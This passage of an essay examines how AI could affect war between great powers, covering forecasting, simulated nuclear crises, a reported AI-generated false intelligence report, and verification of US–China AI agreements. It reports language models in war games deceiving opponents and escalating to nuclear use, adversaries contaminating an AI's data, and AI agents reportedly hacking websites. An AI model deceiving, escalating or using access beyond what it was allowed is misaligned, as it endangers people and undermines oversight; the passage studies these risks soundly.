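*War Is in the Error Term* gives a reason to expect few preventive wars. Once A has crippled B, A is the one whose promises can't be trusted, so the fighting should continue until one side can't go on. Governments would foresee such a long and expensive war and usually avoid it. But an attacker may not expect to fight to the finish. Israel, for example, correctly expected that it could destroy one building and go home.

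### What satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites are the nearest precedent for a sudden improvement in intelligence. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, better satellite photographs had led them to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. This ended the fear of a "missile gap" and removed one reason for the United States to act rashly.

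In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Nikita Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his nuclear strength, and some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The satellites had corrected an American error, but by exposing Soviet weakness they also gave the Soviet government a reason to change the balance quickly.

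Over a longer period, reconnaissance satellites appear to have reduced conflict. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, in *Spying from Space* (2021), compared states with and without the satellites and linked them to fewer serious military disputes. This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view because it concerns what states did rather than what a model predicts. But the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the satellites from other differences between the states. For decades only a few rich and powerful states had satellites, and most of those states also had nuclear weapons.

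States also learn to hide from surveillance. In 1995 American satellites spotted India preparing for a nuclear test, and the United States showed Indian officials some of the evidence while urging them to stop. When India prepared for the tests it carried out in May 1998, its engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in place before the satellites passed overhead, and American intelligence missed the preparations.

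An adversary could mislead an AI system that looks for patterns. Egypt held repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, so Israeli officers had become used to seeing troops there. A state that knew which signs its rival's AI associated with an attack could produce them every few months until the rival stopped reacting. It could also plant false documents where the AI would find them. More data would help only if the adversary couldn't contaminate it.

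### Facts that don't exist yet

Satellite images can show how many tanks an army has, but not how hard people will fight. In early 2022 American intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, yet many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Scott Berrier, the general who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told Congress that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

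Better access to Ukrainian files might not have corrected this mistake. Resolve depends partly on what people value, but it is also a decision, and President Zelensky could have decided to leave Kyiv. A leader may not know how much risk he will accept until he has to choose. This matters most in Fearon's auction in risk between nuclear powers, because a forecaster cannot look up a bid the leader has not yet decided on.

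A state can also make its behaviour unpredictable on purpose. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon imagines a general who chooses between several lines of attack by tossing coins in private. An AGI could not know which one he would choose until he gave the order, because it would lack the detailed physical information needed to predict the coins. The same applies to the earlier example of secret arming, in which B arms with probability 0.6. A perfect analysis of B's incentives would give A only that probability, so A would need a spy or a sensor to find out whether B had armed.

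An AI mediator also could not count on getting the truth by asking both governments for it. Fearon points to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies, roughly, that no procedure can guarantee honest answers about preferences in every kind of collective decision. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, but an AI might still find a procedure that works well for a particular dispute, and agreed inspections could supply some of the missing facts.

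### How well can anyone predict a war?

Gartzke's coin-toss argument implies a limit on forecasting war as well as explaining it. He compares international politics to a poker game in which each player's cards never change. The players would soon learn each other's hands and stop betting, since those with bad cards would have no reason to play. War similarly requires uncertainty that the governments can't resolve. If a forecaster with the same information could see that a crisis would end in war, so could the governments, and they would settle.

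He therefore expects researchers to get better at predicting crises but to do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. Coletta and Gartzke later showed that his original example was wrong to suggest a 50% chance of war, because A takes its own losses from war into account and demands less. The correct figure in the example with C at 0.5 is 30%, and it would be 40% if A's losses were 0.1 instead of 0.2. Researchers can rarely measure these losses, so they don't know what proportion of crises should end in war if the theory is right.

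The argument allows for a forecaster who knows more than the participants. An intelligence agency that had penetrated both governments might see that A was about to demand more than B would accept. Wars caused by commitment problems are also easier to foresee, since in theory they can happen even when both sides have complete information. If AI removed most uncertainty, such wars might make up a larger share of those that remained. A forecast would give governments more time to prevent them, but it would not make either side's promises more believable.

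Research findings are broadly consistent with Gartzke. In *Early Warning Signals for War in the News* (2014), Chadefaux used a century of newspaper articles to measure international tension week by week. Using only information available at the time, he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. But in *Market Anticipations of Conflict Onsets* (2017), he examined government bond yields back to 1816 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war and to be surprised when it came. One possible reason, he suggests, is that people may prevent the wars they see coming, so the wars that do occur are disproportionately the ones they missed.

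Modern systems for forecasting political violence mostly deal with conflict inside countries. Recent violence is the best guide to future violence, so continuing wars are much easier to predict than new ones. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the outbreak of violence in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. War between great powers is an extreme case of this problem. High accuracy is easy to achieve when an event is very rare. If a war begins in one of every 1,000 cases, a system that always predicts peace is right 99.9% of the time.

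General-purpose AI models are becoming good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions about economics, politics, conflict and other subjects. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do.

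An AI system that matched the superforecasters would be useful to any foreign ministry, but its accuracy would have been measured on questions that resolve quickly. Fearon objects that nobody has real test data for a war between the United States and China, so forecasters have to rely on simulations full of assumptions. AGI might improve the simulations, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or "highly misleading".

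Suppose an AI system puts the American chance of winning a war over Taiwan at 60%, and a sceptic puts it at 50%. Analysts would need to observe roughly 200 similar wars to tell with reasonable confidence which forecast was right. They could test parts of the forecast separately, such as how many missiles would get through or how long ammunition would last. This would improve on intuition, but the parts they could not test, including the resolve of each side's leaders, might matter more.

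### Two governments, two machines

Even an excellent forecast won't make two governments agree on their chances in a war unless both believe it. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American system that predicted an American victory, since Washington might have run the system 20 times and published the most intimidating result. Washington could prove its honesty by sharing the system and the data, but the data would include the military secrets that made the forecast useful.

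Two governments' AI systems might also produce different forecasts without any deception. When there is no record of similar wars, a forecast depends on assumptions about how such a war would go, and each government would probably build its own doctrine into its system. The systems would then reproduce the differing priors that can lead to mutual optimism, and officials might hold those priors more firmly because a computer had confirmed them.

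Some research on chatbots supports this worry. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton study, flattering answers gave people false confidence. Neither study involved generals estimating the odds of a war. A careful agency could also instruct its system to argue against the official view. But if an American and a Chinese general each had a flattering assistant, their estimates of the odds would move further apart.

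### Simulated nuclear crises

People who use an AI for forecasts will soon also ask it what to do. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three models behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two rival superpowers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and its rival had a leader who was comfortable with risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

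In some of the seven crisis scenarios, backing down could cost a state its allies. Others involved competition for resources, fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from total surrender to a full nuclear attack. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

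The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes tried to deceive them. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations, which counts against the hopeful argument's assumption that states will settle once they believe each other.

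Deadlines changed the results dramatically:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

These figures exclude the games that models played against themselves. Payne found that one model was passive when a crisis had no time limit, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. An official who described the same crisis with and without a deadline might therefore get very different advice.

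The games are weak evidence about how AI would affect a real crisis. Each model played only twelve games against rivals, and every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. In the bargaining model of war, a player that loses no real cities has zero cost of war unless it takes the imaginary losses seriously. The AI models also played leaders rather than advising them, and newer models may behave differently.

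Payne did not compare language models with human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did. In its simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. They were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario, and they did not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. That last weakness may be the most serious for a government trying to estimate a particular rival's resolve.

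### A false report about a Chinese ship

A reported incident in 2026 suggests how an AI error could enter a real crisis. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *US military AI blunder*, Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's account, an analyst had used a chatbot to examine secret signals intelligence together with public information, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report.

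Four sources told CNN the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Officials looked at the report again shortly before the operation, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an article for The Intercept, Biddle treats the incident as a narrow escape from nuclear war. His account comes from CNN, which relied on anonymous sources and got no response to its questions from the Pentagon. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Only one source is cited for the opinion that a war nearly started. Even if the Americans had boarded the ship, China would still have had to decide how to respond.

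American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but the two governments had time to arrange the search. In 2026, if CNN's sources are right, the aircraft were already in the air when somebody checked the report.

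## Verified agreements and credible promises of restraint

The search of the *Yinhe* ended the dispute because both governments accepted the inspectors' report on one ship's cargo. Limits on AI would need inspections for as long as the limits lasted, and violations would be much harder to recognise. Even perfect inspectors could tell a declining state only what its rival was doing now, not what the rival would do once it was strong enough to ignore the agreement.

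Verification helps with that later danger only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose B signs an agreement, breaks it in secret, and gains 2 percentage points a month in its chance of winning a war. If A needs three months to discover this and restart its own programme, B has gained 6 points. That is below the 11-point threshold for a war that destroys 10% of the stake, so A can afford to sign and rely on the inspectors. If B gains 5 points a month, it will be 15 points stronger before A can react, and A may prefer to attack rather than sign. Roughly, the agreement is safe when

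(time to detect and respond) × (speed of the shift) < d / (1 − d),

where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. A fast takeoff would raise the speed of the shift, perhaps by more than inspectors could cut the delay. And if B gained an overwhelming advantage, A could catch it cheating the same day and still be unable to do anything about it.

### Checking what a rival is building

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting systems can do, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026). The technical report it summarizes, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), concentrates on limiting the computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Scher and Thiergart would rather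 restrict dangerous AI directly, but they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule. They also assume that leaders already want an agreement.

Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could track them through *chip accounting*, registering each chip as it leaves the factory, requiring owners to report where it goes, and sending inspectors to check a sample. A chip could also help prove its location by using a built-in key to sign a reply to a server's coded message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, allowing for the trip both ways. That is precise enough to distinguish Texas from Shanghai, but not two nearby data centres.

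The register would omit chips that smugglers had already moved, or that a state had made in an undeclared factory. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. A hidden one with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, so inspectors who might overlook 10,000 chips could not rule out a violation within the year. A limit on computation would also not cover improvements in algorithms.

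*Site inspection* has a long record in nuclear arms control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to weapons, with the needs of AI agreements. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, measure electricity use and check the cables for the very fast links between chips that training a large model requires. But a forbidden training run leaves behind no material that inspectors could weigh or find traces of, as IAEA inspectors do with uranium, and its product is a file that somebody can copy and carry out of the building.

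*Hardware mechanisms* would use a device in or beside the chip that could record how much computation the chip does, or stop it from working in a group larger than the agreement allows. The most ambitious version, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, could enforce rules that governments change over time. Patell and Guest report that its designers think it may take several years to develop. Chips already in use would lack the device, and an owner who physically holds a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it.

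*Training records* cover what happened during a declared run. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick an interval, repeat the training from one copy to the next on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the saved copy. If the developer had falsified 10 out of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeated 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. If it had falsified 50, the chance would be over 99%. These checks would not expose a run that the developer never declared.

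| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing or diverted chips | Chips that never entered the register, better algorithms | Possible with existing technology, but no shared register exists |
| Site inspection | Undeclared equipment at a known site | Secret sites, the purpose of a computation | Routine for nuclear sites, untried for an AI agreement |
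| Hardware mechanisms | Forbidden uses of equipped chips | Older chips, skilled tampering | Years away in the most flexible form |
| Training records | False claims about a declared run | Undeclared runs | Research stage |

A state can also watch its rival from outside through *national technical means*, which are satellites and other sources that need little or no access from the rival. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes these from methods that need the rival's permission or special rules for hardware. National technical means are available now and are best at finding large buildings with large power supplies.

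*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms in six layers, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Layers can make up for one another's failures. If three independent methods each have a 70% chance of exposing a forbidden run at a declared data centre, a cheat has less than a 3% chance of escaping all three. But Baker and colleagues stress that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. If the same inspectors have only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a cheat will build one rather than use a declared site.

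The hardest part of an inspector's job is establishing that something doesn't exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such negative claims are difficult to verify. According to IAPS's notice of the report, the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust. That is the right way to test a method that a hostile government would try to defeat, although only a trial against real opponents could show whether the assumptions were pessimistic enough.

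### Inspectors who learn too much

Better inspection would not necessarily produce more agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle much like Fearon's: two states that arm against each other could usually get the same result by negotiating, and save the money. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's arms to prove compliance, but not so much that the arms become easy to attack.

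Suppose A would lose 0.15 of the stake by attacking B's data centres, and would prevent a loss of 0.3 if the attack worked. Without inspections, the attack has a 40% chance of working, so it would save A 0.12 on average. That is less than A would lose, so A does not attack. If B then lets in inspectors, who learn where the backup generators are and how the cooling works, and this raises the chance to 70%, the attack would save A 0.21 on average and A would gain by attacking. B can foresee this, so it may refuse inspections even though it has nothing to hide and wants an agreement.

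An agreement is possible only if each side can reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing enough to help an attacker. For some weapons, this may be impossible. Throughout the 1990s, Iraq complained that the United Nations teams looking for its weapons were spying for Washington. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

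AI could widen or close the gap between the two levels. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make both monitoring and espionage easier. A register of chips, for instance, is also a list of targets. Mutual assured AI malfunction, the system of deterrence by sabotage, depends on each state being able to attack the other's programme, so both have a reason to keep inspectors out.

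AI programmes also have commercial secrets. An inspector who can confirm that a training method is permitted may be able to copy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore defines ideal verification as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Nuclear inspections have come close to this. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could do something similar for AI. A sealed device might examine a developer's records and report only whether a training run was within the agreed limit.

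Both governments would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of hiding something in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American legislators had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegations. A device that both sides designed together, and that each could inspect by taking apart randomly chosen units before use, would probably meet less suspicion than one built by an American company.

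### Civilian technology and the case for a cartel

Unlike a ban on a type of missile, which costs the civilian economy almost nothing, a ban on advanced AI chips could cost it a great deal. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how states try to limit competition in military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. They argue that having both military and civilian uses does not by itself make a technology impossible to control. Arms control depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

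Agreements to limit military uses of AI are hard to verify for two reasons. The same computers can design medicines or plan air raids, so inspectors would have to examine the computation itself rather than just count machines. Such intrusive inspections are also more dangerous to allow, because the same systems may run logistics, banking and intelligence analysis, and inspecting them would expose much more than the activity being checked.

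In the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI powers form a cartel to control who else can obtain the means of building the most advanced systems. Nuclear exports provide a precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers met in London to agree on common export rules. The two superpowers cooperated despite the Cold War because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

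A cartel would be easier to verify than a limit on the members' own programmes, since chip shipments are more visible than laboratory experiments. It could also make a bilateral deal safer by preventing a third country from building the data centres that the first two had given up. However, it would do little about a shift in power between Washington and Beijing, the shift most likely to cause a war between them. Each member would also be tempted to sell to outsiders while the other held back. And because the United States currently restricts China's access to chips, China has good reason to build up other suppliers and little reason to police the present ones. Washington might have to relax some of those restrictions to get a cartel, and so give up part of the lead they are meant to protect.

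### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that verification would let the two countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. That may be true while they are roughly level. Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it had a decisive advantage, could convince other states that it would not use that advantage to destroy their sovereignty, which they call trampling. The same question would arise for China if it were ahead.

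They give two reasons to doubt such promises. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. A deposit worth 5% of national income would be worth only 0.5% after the economy had grown tenfold. The *type shift problem* is that the state's intentions may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive leader, or the same leader may want more once the state is able to take more.

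A state can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost, and Patell and Guest distinguish four ways of doing this:

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example | Would it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Only if the punishment outweighs the gain |
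| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large gift to its rival | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments to a joint research centre | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping the promise | A deposit that another country holds | Only if the deposit outweighs the gain |

Their appendix models each signal as a game. In the tying-hands game, state B is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state A decides whether to attack before B gains it. If they fight now, each loses 0.1. If A waits and B then dominates it, A loses 0.5. An aggressive B would gain 0.4 by dominating A, while a restrained B would gain nothing. A doesn't know which kind B is. B promises restraint and will suffer a penalty of m if it breaks the promise.

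We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. An aggressive B keeps its promise only if m is at least 0.4, and a restrained B has no reason to break its promise. So if m is at least 0.4, A is safe with either kind of B and does not attack. This is Patell and Guest's condition that the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance.

Suppose m is only 0.15. An aggressive B will gain 0.25 overall by breaking its promise. It will still make the promise, because refusing would reveal its intentions and start a war in which it would lose 0.1. Both kinds of B therefore make the same promise, so hearing it doesn't change A's estimate of the chance that B is aggressive. A expects to lose 0.5 times that chance if it waits and 0.1 if it attacks, so it waits if it puts the chance below 20%.

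B can't solve this by spending money in advance. A restrained B would pay up to 0.1 to avoid the war, but an aggressive B would pay up to 0.5, because it would also gain 0.4 from dominance. An aggressive B would therefore make any payment that a restrained B would, and gain more from it, so paying can't show that B is restrained. This reverses the usual signal of resolve, in which the determined state is willing to pay more.

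The appendix then covers the case where intentions can change. If B is restrained today but may become aggressive before it gains its advantage, A waits only if the chance of that change is at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. A 5% chance each year comes to about 23% over five years, which is enough to make A attack a state it currently trusts. Patell and Guest present this as a way the tying-hands solution can fail. But a penalty of 0.4 or more would also restrain a leader who turned aggressive later, as long as he valued dominance at 0.4 like the others. A new leader is dangerous if he values dominance at more than 0.4, or if the penalty is no longer effective.

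Probably no public pledge carries so large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation.

Still, A may not be sure that the danger is real. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that B would get it first if so, and a 60% chance that B would then use it. The combined chance is 9%. A's expected loss from waiting is 0.045, which is less than the cost of war, so A has no reason to attack. If A puts each of these chances at 80%, its expected loss is about 0.26. B would then have to persuade A that the chance of B using the advantage was below about 31%. That gives B a reason to try modest measures, even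 ones that would be inadequate alone.

### Giving up the option

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make domination impossible or very difficult, so A would no longer have to guess B's intentions. B might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, such as the ability to design new superweapons. Or it might build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even when B's own government orders them to.

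Patell and Guest acknowledge several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. Even harmless-looking research can produce a technology that makes its owner dominant. A restrained system might also help to build an unrestrained successor. A would have to confirm that B's known systems were harmless and that B had no others, so it would still have to search for secret data centres.

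Some weaker measures need no breakthrough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or end the "waived" status that lets the Pentagon restrict what it tells Congress about its most secret programmes, at least for weapons derived from AI. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which might not cover a one-day strike by machines. New rules meant to reassure China could also alarm it, because Chinese leaders might infer that the United States was about to acquire the weapons it was regulating.

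Patell and Guest also describe three speculative devices. One is an *escrow*, in which the United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement would last as long as the chips stayed there. If a deposit were instead returned on a fixed date, a state could wait until then to attack. But the United States might try to capture the chips during the attack, and any president would find it very hard to send abroad chips that mattered enough to restrain the country.

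*Active shields* are weapons that work only in defence. The weapon would have to determine whether an enemy had attacked, and both its owner and the enemy would have a reason to deceive it. A simpler version would disable itself outside a permitted area, since a weapon can determine its location more easily than who started a war. Either kind would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up a large part of the arsenal and inspectors could confirm that nobody had removed the restrictions.

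With *automatic degradation*, evidence of a first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a penalty of roughly this form. Once a member reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China denied that the move was valid, which shows that governments can still dispute an automatic penalty. Iran is also much weaker than a great power, and no great power has agreed to install such a mechanism against itself.

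### Could an AI system keep the promise?

AI developers already publish documents, often called model specifications, that set out how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. They compare this to treaty-following AI, an idea that Maas and Olasunkanmi developed in 2025. If AI systems ran much of a state's armed forces and refused to break its treaties, a new president could not simply order them to violate one.

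Software can stay the same when leaders change, which would solve the type shift problem. But if nobody can alter a system's principles, nobody can correct mistakes in them, and a government could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. A system that someone can alter requires A to trust that person. B could also keep in reserve a copy that obeys its orders.

Handing enforcement to an automatic system also creates a risk of error. Suppose the system has a 1% chance each year of wrongly concluding that B has attacked someone, and responds by shutting down B's defences. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such error is almost 10%. A rival might also learn how to trigger the error just before an attack. B would want a way to override the system, and A would then wonder when B would use it. Existing AI agents give reason to doubt that enforcement should be handed over.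 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

AI looks more useful for helping inspectors than for enforcing a treaty itself. A system could read confidential training records in a sealed room, report yes or no on whether they showed compliance, and have its memory erased before it was removed. Each government could run its own checker on the same records and call for human inspectors when the answers differed. An error would then lead to a dispute between officials rather than a shutdown of either side's forces. These checks would help prove current compliance, but they would not restrain a state that no longer cared about being caught.

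### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit then produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, which Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports.

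A channel for incidents could help keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could call Beijing to explain, but it would also call a real attack an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deberate, and that Washington could produce the agent's records in 90% of real accidents but forge them convincingly in only 20% of attacks. A denial alone would leave Beijing's estimate at 30%, while a denial with the records would lower it to about 9%. The channel would therefore be much more useful if the governments agreed in advance what evidence to exchange. Before the November meeting, however, they had not publicly defined an "incident", and an investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether it would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

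Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

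On its face, that goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, finds that neither side has explained how it would work. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector might confirm that a weapon had a button for a human to press, but not that the human would do more than approve every attack the machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that wartime pressure could push commanders into such automatic approval unless the two countries defined which decisions must stay with people.

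The dispute over chips meanwhile worsened on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a warm meeting in Shenzhen that produced a pledge to cooperate more on AI but no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

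Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit near Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' page relaying a South China Morning Post report, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the topics. Agreeing on what counts as an incident and naming the officials at each end of the line would be a small result that both governments could check.
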